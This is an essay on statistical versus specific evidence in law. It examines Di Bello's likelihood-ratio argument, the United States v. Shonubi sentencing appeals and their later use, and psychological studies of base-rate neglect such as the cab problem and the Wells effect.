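Di Bello and colleagues support their third premise by asking how anyone could calculate a likelihood ratio for specific guilt. The denominator, the probability that an innocent person has a record, is easy to estimate. Few people commit burglaries, so it is close to the share of the whole population with a record, which they set at 1%. The numerator is the probability that whoever committed this particular burglary has a record, and they think we usually do not know it.

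Their model divides burglaries into four equally common settings. The share of burglars with a record ranges from 40% to 95% across the settings and averages 73.75%. The last column of the table is for a suspect who is already 10% likely to be guilty based on other, unrelated evidence.

| Setting | Burglars with a record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 | 82% |
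| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 | 89% |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 | 91% |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 | 91% |
| Average of all four | 73.75% | 74 | 89% |

If the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day, an investigator who used the generic ratio of 74 would overstate the evidence, because the correct ratio is 40. The general lesson is sound, and it is an instance of the reference-class problem in which the classes consist of crimes instead of people.

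In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have a record, each resident starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of having committed this burglary. There is a 40% chance that the burglar is one of the 1,000, so each person with a record now has a probability of 1 in 2,500, and everyone else has a probability of 1 in 165,000. The record has made a person 40 times more likely to have committed this burglary than at the start. The resulting probability is still only 0.04%, so nobody should convict on a record alone, but evidence can be probative even when it is far too weak for a conviction.

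The paper describes the specific ratio inconsistently. The ratio is unknown in the main argument and 40 in the model. When comparing its view with the sensitivity account, the paper puts the ratio close to one, on the grounds that a defendant would fit the profile whether or not he committed the crime. Only a ratio close to one would establish the third premise, and the ratio would be one only if burglars in that setting were no more likely than anybody else to have a record. Likelihood ratios do not require the crime to cause the evidence, so the ratio can exceed one even though committing a burglary last Tuesday would not have given the man his old conviction.

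### Can we average over what we don't know?

Suppose a court knows only that the burglary belonged to one of the four settings. A Bayesian would weight each share by the probability of its setting and use the average of 73.75%, or a ratio of about 74. Di Bello and colleagues reject this averaging. They compare the case with an eyewitness identification about which we know nothing, not even the distance, the lighting or whether the witness was wearing her glasses. The identification could be excellent evidence or no better than chance. They say the proper response is to admit that we cannot tell whether the testimony is evidence at all, "not to average over all possible cases".

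The paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply so far, but its own model contains an answer. The unknown likelihood ratio lies between 40 and 95. A court that refuses to average over these values can still see that every one of them makes guilt more probable, and that the suspect's probability of guilt rises from 10% to between 82% and 91%. The second premise depends only on whether the evidence raises the probability of guilt, so the exact ratio doesn't matter.

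The witness example has the same structure. Suppose she picks the right one of two equally likely suspects 90% of the time in good light and 50% of the time in bad light. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in good light and 1 in bad light. If good and bad light are equally likely, she is right 70% of the time on average, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. Even without averaging, we know that her statement either supports the suspect she picks or makes no difference, so it would be strange to give it no weight. Refusing to average would also rule out much ordinary evidence. For example, the figures of 0.05 and 0.5 for Alex's alibi are averages over honest friends, forgetful friends and liars, and investigators do not know which kind of friend he has.

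The case for refusing to average would be stronger if the possible ratios fell on both sides of one. Suppose there were a fifth setting, equally common, in which only 0.5% of burglars had a record, so that a record would halve the odds of guilt. The average ratio over the five settings would be about 59, but a court that knew nothing about the setting could not be sure that the record counted against the defendant. Someone who distrusts the weights could then reasonably decline to use the average. Di Bello and colleagues would need to show that real profiles have ratios on both sides of one, since their example does not.

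This is part of a wider disagreement about what probabilities are for. In *In Defence of Subjectivity*, Bozza, Taroni and Aitken respond to a similar worry from the legal philosopher Anne Ruth Mackor about probabilities in criminal cases. They argue that missing frequency data are not an insurmountable obstacle, because a probability represents a decision-maker's state of knowledge. On that view, an unknown share is one more thing to be uncertain about. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, are more concerned about cases in which the probability of guilt comes almost entirely from a single statistical model. Unlike most recent writers, they do not explain the unease by claiming that other evidence has some special quality.

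A version of the concern raised in the paper applies on either view. An average of 74 that would drop to 40 if somebody looked up the address is a less stable basis for a verdict than a ratio of 74 that already takes the address into account. This is a reason to look up the address, and perhaps to acquit if the prosecution has not done so, but it does not make the record irrelevant.

The denominator of the ratio is probably less reliable than the numerator. The 1% figure applies to a random member of the public, but police looking for a burglar often begin with known burglars. Suppose they check the 1,000 people with records against a shoeprint that 1% of people would match, and find ten matches. A juror might give each of the ten a 10% chance of guilt, multiply the odds by 40 because the defendant has a record, and arrive at 82%. But everyone on the list has a record, so having one doesn't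 distinguish the defendant from the other nine. The 10% also assumes that the burglar is on the list, and in a wealthy area during the day there is only a 40% chance of that, so the correct figure is about 4%.

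## What happened when a court demanded specific evidence?

In the 1990s, the length of Charles Shonubi's prison sentence depended on the difference between specific and general evidence. Shonubi, a Nigerian who lived in New Jersey, earned $12,000 a year collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge. On 10 December 1991 he flew into New York from Lagos via Amsterdam. A customs inspector questioned him and found his answers suspicious. An X-ray showed foreign bodies in his digestive tract, and in detention he passed 103 balloons containing an estimated 427.4 grams of heroin.

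Shonubi turned down a plea bargain that might have given him 30 months in prison, and a jury convicted him of importing the heroin and possessing it with intent to distribute. There were signs that he had smuggled before. Judge Cardamone (1993) wrote in *United States v. Shonubi* that Shonubi's passport recorded five journeys, but his work attendance records showed absences for eight. Shonubi also could not explain how he had afforded eight return tickets at $900 or more each. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that he had made eight trips in 15 months and carried heroin on all of them.

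The earlier trips mattered because the federal Sentencing Guidelines tied the sentence for a drug offence to the weight of the drugs. Judges had to count drugs from related crimes, even uncharged ones, as if the defendant had been convicted of them. Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. This raised Shonubi's sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein sentenced him to 151 months.

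Shonubi appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Cardamone, writing for the court, agreed that Shonubi had made eight trips and that one could infer he carried heroin each time. But Cardamone found no proof that every load weighed 427.4 grams, and he dismissed the total as "surmise and conjecture". He wrote that a court needs "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or live testimony, to calculate a quantity for sentencing.

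Cardamone also wrote that only speculation linked Shonubi to any heroin beyond the 427.4 grams. That cannot be right if Shonubi carried heroin on seven other trips, because the total must then have been higher, though by an unknown amount.

### Seven loads that nobody weighed

Weinstein held a long hearing to find out. The government's expert, David Boyum, used official records of 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers whom customs had caught at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's trips. Their loads averaged 432.1 grams, with a median of 414.5. Boyum had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. In 75% of the runs, the seven loads totaled more than 2,712.6 grams.

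David Schum, one of the court-appointed experts, thought that couriers learn to carry more with practice. He reached this view partly by putting a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and thinking about swallowing them. Judge Newman (1997) noted in *United States v. Shonubi* that nothing indicates he swallowed any. Schum assumed that Shonubi's first load matched the lightest of the 117 loads and that his loads then rose to 427.4 grams, either in equal steps or a little more slowly.

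Weinstein made his own estimate. He put the probability that Shonubi carried heroin at 99% for the last trip and 95% for the one before, falling by five points for each earlier trip. He then multiplied each probability by a low guess at that trip's load and added the results. The total is hard to interpret because a load multiplied by its probability is an average, not an amount that Shonubi probably exceeded.

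The table adds the last load to Boyum's figure so that every row covers all eight trips. It also includes a very low estimate of what Shonubi would have imported if he had carried only about 55 grams on each earlier trip. Schum's total of 1,930 grams implies that the lightest of the 117 couriers carried that much.

| Method | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 g |
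| Boyum's simulation (75% probability of more than this) | 3,140 g |
| Weinstein's estimate, counting every trip | 2,110 g |
| Schum's estimate, with loads rising in equal steps | 1,930 g |
| Schum's estimate, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Lightest known load on each earlier trip | 813 g |
| Weinstein's estimate, counting only the last two trips | 752 g |

The Guidelines required only a bracket, not an exact figure. The last load alone put Shonubi in the bracket from 400 to 700 grams. His total would reach one kilogram if he had averaged only 82 grams on each earlier trip, about a fifth of what he carried on the last one. Weinstein found that the total was between one and three kilograms. The appeals court had also ordered Weinstein to increase the sentence because Shonubi had lied under oath, and this increase and the higher bracket together led him back to 151 months.

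Boyum's simulation treats the seven loads as unrelated, which is a weakness because one man's loads probably resemble each other. If every courier has a habitual load, a fairer simulation would pick one courier at random and multiply his load by seven. The average total would be the same, but the results would spread about 2.6 times as widely, so a small total would be more likely.

The other weakness is that customs had caught all 117 couriers, whereas Shonubi's seven earlier loads got through. Weinstein asked his fellow judges whether they thought people who carry more are more likely to be caught. If they are, the records overstate the usual load. Suppose half of all loads weigh 200 grams and half 400, and customs officers catch 5% of the light ones and 10% of the heavy ones. The loads they catch will average about 333 grams, and those that get through about 297.

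This is the same sort of problem as in the police search on the island, where the strength of a match as evidence depended on how the suspect was found. But a bias of this size would hardly matter here. For Shonubi's total to be below 700 grams, the seven loads he got past customs would have had to average less than 39 grams, whereas the loads customs caught averaged 432.

### "What Shonubi had done"

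The Second Circuit rejected the new sentence too. Newman, writing for the court, said that specific evidence must point "specifically" to an amount of drugs for which the defendant himself is responsible. The court had wanted evidence of what Shonubi had done, but the records of the 117 couriers described other people. Newman conceded that the records arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but they were still not specific evidence, as Shonubi's expert and the court-appointed experts had told Weinstein.

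Newman also corrected what he took to be Weinstein's misreading of "specific" as "direct". That reading would have excluded all circumstantial evidence, from which a court has to infer the fact in question. But the court's own examples of specific evidence included drug records, which are circumstantial. A judge can, for example, infer a sale of 50 grams from a ledger entry for that amount, but the entry doesn't directly show that the sale took place.

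Some of the evidence Newman rejected did concern Shonubi personally. Weinstein had watched him testify and judged that he was overconfident and had little aversion to risk. Newman replied that this was not evidence of how much he carried on the seven trips. His rule therefore requires evidence to concern both the defendant's own conduct and the amount of drugs. Di Bello draws a similar distinction between person-specific and event-specific evidence, and Newman in effect required evidence to be both.

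The definition is close to circular, since it explains "specific" by "specifically". A judge who did not already know which evidence was specific would have to rely on the examples. The two conditions are more informative, but Shonubi's last load seems to satisfy them, since it was his and it was an amount of heroin. Yet the court had refused to infer anything from it about the other trips.

If the rule required evidence about the amount on the very trip in question, it would be too strict for the cases that Cardamone cited to support it. In one of them, the proof consisted of a defendant's admission, some seized heroin and a conservative estimate of how long he had been selling. The main use of such an estimate is to multiply it by a rate of sales.

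Sensitivity, the test Enoch and colleagues applied to the Blue Bus case, offers a better reading. If Shonubi had carried smaller loads on his earlier trips, an honest ledger, a candid admission or an accomplice's testimony would probably have been different. But the records of the 117 couriers would have been the same, and so would his last load if the earlier ones were smaller because he was still learning. Sensitivity also explains why the court could accept the passport and attendance records as proof of the trips, since those records would probably have been different if he had stayed at home.

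On this reading the rule is not circular, but evidence that fails it can still be strong. Suppose a courier is either a heavy carrier, half of whose loads exceed 400 grams, or a light carrier, only 5% of whose loads do. Catching Shonubi with 427.4 grams then multiplies the odds that he was a heavy carrier by ten. It has no such effect on the odds for other couriers, so the last load is specific evidence about Shonubi on the working account given at the start. It is general only with respect to his trips, because it bears on all seven in much the same way. Whether it counts as specific therefore depends on whether the "case" is the man or the trip, which Newman's definition does not specify.

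### Four balloons out of 103

Even the 427.4 grams was an extrapolation. A forensic chemist had picked four of the 103 balloons at random, found the average weight of heroin in them, and multiplied it by 103. The four balloons together held only about 17 grams. Weinstein asked why a court that accepted this estimate would not accept a similar one for the earlier trips.

Newman gave three reasons. Shonubi had never objected to the estimate for the last trip. That estimate set the quantity for crimes of which a jury had convicted him, whereas the estimate for the earlier trips would punish him for crimes that nobody had charged. The estimate for the last trip also came from his own balloons rather than from 117 other people.

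The lack of an objection doesn't affect the strength of the evidence. A court can reasonably treat an unchallenged figure as settled, but the four balloons would have been just as good a sample if Shonubi's lawyer had objected to them. The difference in purpose doesn't affect their strength either. It is a reason to demand more proof before punishing uncharged conduct, and it would apply equally if the evidence were a ledger or a confession.

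Only the third reason concerns evidence, and it doesn't account for both of the court's decisions. Weinstein calculated his original figure of 3,419.2 grams by multiplying Shonubi's last load by the number of trips Shonubi had made. He used no data about anyone else, and the court rejected that figure too.

A footnote to Newman's opinion gives a better reason, from the defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein. The chemist chose the four balloons at random, so nothing about a balloon made it more likely to end up in the sample. The eighth trip was not a random choice, because it was the last trip and the one on which customs caught the defendant, and either fact might be associated with an unusually large load. Newman added that the point applied especially to the 117 couriers. Finkelstein was distinguishing a random sample from an observational study, in which whatever determines the selection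 may also affect the result.

Testing randomly chosen balloons was also likely to reveal a large error. If half of the 103 balloons had contained no heroin, the chance that all four tested balloons contained it would have been about 6%. But the test could easily miss a small error, and a small error could have changed the sentence. If seven balloons had contained no heroin, the total would have been about 398 grams, just below the 400-gram bracket, and four random picks would have missed all seven about 75% of the time.

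Hardly anyone would worry about this, because a smuggler has little reason to swallow an empty balloon. But that is a generalisation about smugglers, and the court relied on it without looking for specific evidence about the other 99 balloons. The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from neighbouring states, has addressed sampling more directly. It told one defendant that chemists need not test every item as long as the extrapolation has an adequate factual basis and the method meets accepted standards of reliability. Those conditions concern the quality of the inference, and judges could apply them to a sample of trips as easily as to a sample of balloons.

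### Is the distinction "almost unintelligible"?

Weinstein obeyed the order and reduced the sentence to 97 months. In his final opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein, 1997), he called that result "compassionate, just and sensible" but rejected the reasoning behind it. American federal law has no category of "specific" evidence. It treats evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and it places almost no limit on what a judge may consider at sentencing. Weinstein thought the new requirement for specific evidence was vague and compared it to practices that began in the Middle Ages, when the law often prescribed which kinds of evidence could prove which kinds of case.

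Weinstein accepted that lawmakers may require special proof for policy reasons, as the US Constitution does when it requires two witnesses, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction. But he said that the appeals court had relied on no such policy. This is unfair to Newman, who had explained that the court adopted the rule as a safeguard because the Guidelines punished uncharged conduct so severely. Weinstein is more persuasive when he points out that the court could simply have held that the estimates did not prove the quantity to the required standard, without inventing a new class of evidence. Given the table above, though, the court would have struggled to explain why the estimates did not prove even 700 grams.

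Philosophers soon disagreed about Newman's decision. Bolinger writes in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that Colyvan, Regan and Ferson praised it in 2001. They stressed that the right reference class is hard to establish and that such statistics are only loosely connected to the defendant's choices. Shonubi was a Nigerian heroin swallower at Kennedy airport, a repeat smuggler and, by his own account to an agent, the owner of the heroin he carried. The typical load might differ for each of these groups.

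*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, which includes drug smuggling among its examples, proposes choosing between classes with model selection, a branch of statistics that compares rival models of the same data. This could help a court decide whether to divide the 117 couriers into smaller groups, but it could not supply data on the class that mattered most, the loads of smugglers who got through, because customs officers never weighed them.

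So Colyvan, Regan and Ferson had good reason to distrust any exact figure for the seven trips. But that does not justify a figure of zero, which is in effect what the court substituted. A court can be unsure which class is right and still see that all the plausible ones support the same conclusion, just as every possible likelihood ratio in the burglary model was well above one. Nobody has suggested a class of heroin swallowers whose typical load is below 39 grams.

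Peter Tillers, a scholar of evidence law, attacked both Newman and his defenders in 2005. Bolinger reports two objections. Tillers called the attempted distinction between specific and non-specific evidence "almost unintelligible", because a strict requirement of specific evidence would rule out every inference from a group to an individual, including inferences from a person's own past behaviour. He also thought that justice or social policy explained the court's decision better than any principle of inference.

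"Almost unintelligible" is too strong, because people can use a distinction reliably in clear cases without being able to define it. Shonubi's expert and the court-appointed experts agreed that records of other couriers were not specific evidence about him, and a ledger in his handwriting clearly would be. But the case supports Tillers's point about past behaviour, since the court refused to infer the weight of seven of Shonubi's loads from the weight of an eighth, even though he had carried all of them.

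Tillers's other objection also has a good deal of support in the opinions. Newman justified the rule by the severity of the Guidelines. He noted that judges elsewhere in the country could consider a much wider range of evidence about related crimes, because such evidence was only one consideration among others there. If the records of the 117 couriers had been worthless as evidence, they would have been worthless in those courts too. Newman even allowed that, once the government had produced some specific evidence, such statistics might help settle whether it had proved the quantity, although he doubted they would then be worth the effort.

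In *The Specific Evidence Rule*, Kotsoglou (2022) accepts that the rule rests on values and defends it for that reason. He thinks no statistical proposition can by itself determine what a court should do about an individual, so every legal system has to choose whether to let group data decide cases. Systems that value personal autonomy and human dignity hold people responsible for their own acts, not those of a group. He finds signs of the same choice in other countries, such as a ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court that a computer simulation could not be conclusive for an individual case.

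Kotsoglou agrees with Newman that specific evidence need not be direct. Courts can convict people of murder without an eyewitness. He thinks they should not accept "undirected" evidence, which implicates the defendant only as a member of a group. He puts a DNA match in this category if there is no other evidence against the defendant. If the defendant had also been stalking the victim, the match would become specific evidence.

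The stalking makes guilt more probable by raising the prior odds, which the match's likelihood ratio then multiplies. The match is no more closely connected with the defendant than before, and its likelihood ratio may not have changed. Kotsoglou's example therefore seems to describe when a whole case is strong enough rather than when a single piece of evidence is specific. English courts have not settled on his view of DNA. He notes that the Court of Appeal has sometimes treated a match as insufficient by itself and sometimes said that no principle prevents a case from depending on one.

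His argument from autonomy also fits Shonubi's case less well than it first appears. Both courts accepted that Shonubi himself had made the earlier trips, and the extra months were his punishment for them. The other couriers' records were used only to estimate how much he had carried. Using other people's behaviour to find out what a man did is different from punishing him for what they did, although a defender of autonomy may object to both. Kotsoglou describes an unbridgeable gap between the balloons that Shonubi had swallowed and those he "might have swallowed" on earlier trips. But the Second Circuit had agreed that he smuggled heroin on those trips too, and only the weight was in doubt.

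### How the court has stated the rule since

Weinstein urged other judges to confine the rule to the facts of Shonubi's case. The Second Circuit did not, but it now states the rule in a way that leaves more room for estimates. Its decision in *U.S.A v. Danzi* (2011) repeats Newman's definition alongside an instruction from the Guidelines that seems to conflict with it. Under that instruction, the judge "shall approximate" the quantity if the drugs that the police seized do not reflect the scale of the offence. *United States v. Sanchez-Reyes* quotes a similar instruction, which also covers cases where the police seized nothing.

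Courts can still reject an estimate that the evidence does not support. In *United States v. Burks*, the court set aside a 48-month sentence because the evidence did not make the trial judge's estimate of the quantity more probable than not. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), a jury found that a conspiracy had involved at least 100 grams of heroin. Both sides agreed that the government had proved 89 grams. The trial judge threw out the jury's finding, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision because no reasonable jury could have found the other 11 grams proved beyond reasonable doubt.

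*Pauling* also contains the court's fullest restatement of the rule. To prove a quantity beyond reasonable doubt, the government must now introduce either specific evidence of it or evidence from which a jury can logically approximate or extrapolate it. Read literally, the second option would allow a good extrapolation from one load to seven, and it applies even under the criminal standard of proof, which is stricter than the one Weinstein had used.

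In *United States v. Cotto* (2023), a short order that does not bind later courts, the Second Circuit accepted such an extrapolation. Eddie Cotto conceded that his offence involved 79 grams of heroin, so the government needed to prove another 21. Police had seized 29.1 grams from a janitor's closet, and one of Cotto's partners told an informant that this was "the week's worth". The conspiracy had lasted more than a year, and witnesses described the group selling heroin regularly. The court held that a jury could infer that the group had sold about as much in at least some other weeks.

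The partner also said that a separate seizure of 9.9 grams would have lasted two or three days. That is 23 to 35 grams a week, which agrees well with his other remark. At 29.1 grams a week, the group would have sold about 1.5 kilograms in a year, but the government needed less than one additional week.

The calculations in *Cotto* and in Weinstein's first sentence both multiplied one known quantity by a number of occasions. In *Cotto*, however, somebody who knew the business had described the quantity as typical. His remark is sensitive in a way that Shonubi's last load is not, because he would probably not have called 29 grams a week's worth if the group had usually sold much less. If Shonubi had told the agents that 427 grams was his usual load, the court would probably have let Weinstein multiply it by eight.

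## How do people weigh specific and general evidence?

The judges in Shonubi's case would have accepted a figure from his own ledger but not one from the records of 117 other couriers. People with no legal training make similar choices. Psychologists have studied these choices since the 1970s, mostly with problems where anyone can calculate how much each kind of evidence should count.

### Jack, Dick and the engineers

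Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that a group of 100 engineers and lawyers included 30 engineers, and told another 86 that it included 70. Everyone read the same five personality sketches. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Participants told that a group of 100 people included 30 engineers gave an average estimate of 50% that a sketch described an engineer. Those told that it included 70 should then have said 84%, but their average was 55%. Participants did understand the numbers, because they correctly answered 30% and 70% when asked about a man picked at random without a description.

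One sketch described Dick as 30, married, able, well motivated and popular with his colleagues. This fits an engineer as well as a lawyer, so the likelihood ratio is one, and each group should have kept to its base rate of 30% or 70%. Both groups instead put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%.

Other experiments have not always reproduced that result. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, mention a similar experiment in which people given an uninformative description relied entirely on the base rate. In most studies, an uninformative description weakened the influence of the base rate but did not remove it.

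Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge probability by similarity. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather mechanical student with little sympathy for others. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, though other participants had estimated that humanities and education had nearly three times as many students as computer science. The graduate students also had little faith in the personality tests behind the sketch, which should have moved their judgments towards the base rate.

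### The cab problem

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when there is no stereotype to match. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

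Imagine 100 such accidents, with each company's share matching its share of the cabs. The cab is Blue in 15 of them, and the witness says so in 12. It is Green in the other 85, and he wrongly says Blue in 17. He therefore says Blue 29 times and is right 12 times, or 41% of the time. In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}=\frac{12}{17}$$

So the cab was probably Green, despite the witness. But people most often say there is an 80% chance it was Blue. Of 52 people Bar-Hillel tested, 36% gave that figure and only about 10% came close to 41%. She and others changed the order of the information, the colours, the base rate and the accuracy of the witness, and most people still based their answers on the witness alone.

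Part of the mistake is the same inversion that made a 5% chance of a false alibi look like a 5% chance of guilt. The witness correctly identifies 80% of Blue cabs, but that doesn't mean 80% of his "Blue" reports are correct. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group how likely the witness was to say "Blue". The typical answer was 15%, the share of Blue cabs, but the correct figure is 29%. They had apparently overlooked the many Green cabs that he would call Blue.

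Doctors and medical students did little better with a medical version. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which researchers told 60 people at Harvard Medical School about a disease affecting one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test never misses a case. Almost half said 95%.

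People can combine two uncertain sources, though not always well. Bar-Hillel gave 27 people a cab problem with two witnesses who disagreed. One witness, right 80% of the time, named the rarer colour, and the other, right 70% of the time, named the more common one. Fourteen people put the probability of the rarer colour at 55%, midway between the 80% and 30% suggested by each statement alone. The correct answer is 23%. When both witnesses named the rarer colour, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. People usually answer 80% when there is only one witness, so adding a second who agreed apparently made them less confident.

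### Causal and incidental base rates

Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence of the cab problem. In the new version, the two companies are about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. The prior odds and the witness are the same, so the correct answer is still 41%. This time the median answer was 60%. People still gave the witness too much weight, but they no longer ignored the base rate.

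Tversky and Kahneman call a base rate causal if it suggests a factor that makes any particular case more likely to turn out one way, and incidental if it does not. Green cabs' large share of accidents is causal because it suggests that Green drivers are reckless, which would apply to whichever Green driver was on the road that night. The large size of the Green fleet is incidental, since it does not make any one Green cab more dangerous.

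Icek Ajzen had found the same contrast in 1977. He asked people how likely a student was to have passed an exam, given a short description of the student's ability. Some were told either that 75% of the class had passed or that 75% had failed. Others were told that a psychologist had deliberately chosen a sample to interview in which either 75% had passed or 75% had failed. Estimates were 34 percentage points higher with the high pass rate than with the low one when the rate described the class, but only 12 points higher when it described the psychologist's sample. If the description had been uninformative, the difference should have been 50 points.

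The class's pass rate shows how hard the exam was, while the pass rate in the psychologist's sample shows only whom he chose to interview. But if the student was one of those he interviewed, the sample's rate should count just as much as the class's.

The two cab problems involve the same arithmetic, but they are not fully equivalent. Using the share of cabs as a prior assumes that Green and Blue cabs are equally prone to this sort of accident, whereas the share of accidents already reflects any difference between them. Schmalbeck objected that the size of a taxi fleet leaves out this difference. People therefore had some reason to trust the share of accidents more. But this cannot justify an answer of 80% to the original problem. That answer would be correct only if each Blue cab were almost six times as likely as a Green one to be in such an accident, and nothing in the problem suggests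 this.

Whether a rate looks causal also depends on what people already believe. Tversky and Kahneman compare Ajzen's exam with a study in which people learned that few participants in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger in distress. Learning this barely changed their predictions about any one participant. They seem to have assumed that the experiment happened to recruit unusually callous people, not that the situation discouraged helping. When later researchers stressed that such a sample was representative, the base rate did affect predictions.

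### Bar-Hillel's ranking by relevance

Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore base rates because they think they should. In her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item override the less relevant one. They combine two items only if both seem equally relevant. The ranking doesn't depend on how informative an item is, which would explain why an uninformative description of Dick could override a good base rate.

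In Bar-Hillel's account, information seems more relevant when it is more specific to the case. Information is specific if it concerns a smaller set that contains the case, or if people can read it causally, as information about the individual members of a group. A witness's statement about one cab is specific in the first way. The accident rate of Green cabs is specific in the second way, because it seems to describe each Green driver. Her definition combines the narrower reference class and the causal connection, which philosophers have mostly treated as rival ideas.

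To test the account, she tried to make the two items of evidence in a problem equally relevant. In one version, the victim did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of the smaller company's cabs have and 20% of the larger company's. This evidence has the same likelihood ratio as the witness's report, but it concerns a type of cab rather than a particular one. In another version, either of two motors in a pumping station may have broken down. One motor has caused 15% of past breakdowns, so the base rate describes a particular motor's history. A testing device that is right 80% of the time indicates that this motor failed.

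| Base rate | Other evidence | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of cabs are Blue | None | 15% | 15% |
| 15% of cabs are Blue | A witness says Blue | 80% | 41% |
| 15% of cab accidents involve Blue cabs | A witness says Blue | 60% | 41% |
| 15% of cabs belong to the smaller company | The victim heard an intercom | 48% | 41% |
| 15% of breakdowns come from one motor | A device points to that motor | 40% | 41% |

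The intercom result is hard to explain in any other way, because the same base rate had hardly any effect when a witness was available. It also shows that people ignore statistics about groups when they have more specific evidence, rather than in all cases.

The causal part of the account matters most when both items are statistics. Bar-Hillel told 37 people that suicide is three times as common among single young adults as among married ones, and that 80% of the age group are married. She then asked how many of 100 suicides in this group were single. The correct answer is 43. Many participants (43%) answered 75, which would be right only if half the age group were single. Both figures described groups rather than individuals, but the suicide rates suggested something about single people's lives, whereas the proportion who were married seemed to be only a fact about the population.

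This way of ranking evidence can lead people to prefer a figure that has almost no bearing on the question. In another problem, 80% of adults report dreaming, and in about 70% of married couples both partners dream or neither does. People are told that Mrs X does not dream and asked how likely it is that her husband does not dream either. Most base their answer on the 70% figure. But if people married without regard to dreaming, both partners would dream in 64% of couples and neither would in 4%, so 68% of couples would match. The figure for couples therefore gives almost no information about Mr X, and his probability of not dreaming is about 20%, the same as any other adult's.

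Bar-Hillel admitted that she had no theory of what makes information seem relevant, and she never asked her participants to rate its relevance. Without an independent measure, researchers risk calling information more relevant just because people gave it more weight. She did cite more direct evidence from Lyon and Slovic, who asked people to choose between reasoned statements about the cab problem. One statement correctly explained why both the base rate and the witness mattered, but half the participants chose the statement that only the witness mattered.

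A competing explanation is that people report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis rather than how probable it is. *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning* notes that experiments on base rates often confound this explanation with the causal one. Confusing support with probability would produce the 80% answer in the original cab problem, but it doesn't by itself explain why the answer fell to 60% when only the base rate changed.

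### Was the neglect overstated?

In 1996 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler reviewed two decades of these experiments and argued that researchers had overstated the base-rate fallacy. In his view, people almost always use base rates to some extent. They rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when a problem gives frequencies instead of probabilities, and when the base rate is more reliable and informative than the evidence about the individual.

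Some of the best-known results support him, at least on a strict reading. The difference between 50% and 55% in the engineer experiment was statistically significant, and even Ajzen's incidental base rate had some effect. But Tversky and Kahneman count gross underweighting as "neglect", so they could accept most of this. The effect in the engineer experiment was five percentage points when it should have been about 30, which is still a large error.

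People also give base rates more weight when an experiment shows them several problems with different rates than when it shows them only one. Koehler could take this as evidence that single-problem experiments make people's reasoning look worse than it is. But Tversky and Kahneman point out that people shown several versions of a problem tend to give more weight to whatever varies, even when it is irrelevant.

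Koehler also objected that researchers apply Bayes' theorem mechanically, without checking whether its assumptions hold or what participants are assuming. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum had raised a similar concern about the cab witness in 1983. A witness who knows that most cabs are Green may want a clearer view before saying Blue. If he called only 40% of Blue cabs Blue, but also only 3% of Green ones, his reports of Blue would be right about 70% of the time, which is much closer to the usual answer. It seems unlikely that many participants reasoned this way, since doing so requires using the base rate, which half of Lyon and Slovic's participants said was irrelevant.

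More recent work suggests that there may be no typical weight that people give a base rate. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, report that answers to standard problems cluster around several separate values, and that irrelevant changes in the description shift them. They propose that people represent each hypothesis by its most noticeable features and use only the statistics that go with those features. The median answer of 60% in the causal cab problem might therefore come from a mix of people who used the base rate, people who used the witness's reliability and people who compromised, with few of them weighing the evidence as the median suggests. Consistent with this, Tversky and Kahneman found that those answers varied widely.

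Bordalo and colleagues' model attributes base-rate neglect to attention, while Bar-Hillel's attributes it to a judgement about relevance. Attention seems to better explain why irrelevant rewording affects people's answers. It less easily accounts for people who read a clear explanation of why the base rate counts and still rejected it.

### Mrs Prob's dog

In the cab problem, people weigh a base rate against a witness's testimony. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells studied what verdicts people reach when a base rate is the only evidence. He adapted the Blue Bus puzzle into a series of scenarios for mock jurors. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes these scenarios in detail.

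A bus kills Mrs Prob's dog on a country road. She is colour-blind and cannot tell whether the bus was blue or grey. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company run buses on the road. In one version, an official testifies that Blue Bus accounts for 80% of the bus traffic. In another, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes up the road logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, but his log entries are right only 80% of the time.

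In both versions, the mock jurors put the probability that a Blue Bus killed the dog at about 80% on average. But 8.2% of them held the company liable when they had only the share of traffic, compared with 67.1% when they had the attendant's log. This difference is known as the Wells effect, and the philosopher Ross cites it as evidence that non-philosophers also resist verdicts based on bare statistics.

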